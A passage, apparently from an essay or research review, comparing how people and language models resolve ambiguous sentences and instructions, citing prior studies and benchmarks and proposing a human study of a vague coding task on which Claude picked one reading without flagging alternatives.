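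Other comparisons with people are mostly indirect. Wildenburg and colleagues cite experiments showing that people also have default interpretations of ambiguous sentences, and may leave an ambiguity unresolved when nothing depends on it. They also cite later work by Webson and others, in which people and models given pairs of sentences without instructions sometimes judged whether one sentence followed from the other. This weakens the earlier argument that only a model that fails to understand would do so. However, Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults reached 60% accuracy on an arbitrary matching rule within 18 trials, without verbal instructions. Models that had to answer with arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog" often struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples, even with proper instructions.

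Some benchmarks compare models with humans directly. For *Trick or Neat*, paid annotators judged ambiguous sentences using instructions similar to the models' prompts, and *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) compares models' judgements of Chinese sentences with those of human annotators. In both cases the participants knew they were looking for ambiguity, so the comparison provides little evidence about who would notice it unprompted.

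None of these studies gave programmers and models the same vague coding tasks. A researcher could easily do so for task 294 by giving fifty programmers the one-sentence description, letting them ask questions or add comments, and counting how many return the largest number without mentioning the alternatives. If most of them did, Claude's ten matching programs would look like an ordinary human default. If most asked questions instead, that would supply the evidence that the reply about competent readers currently lacks.
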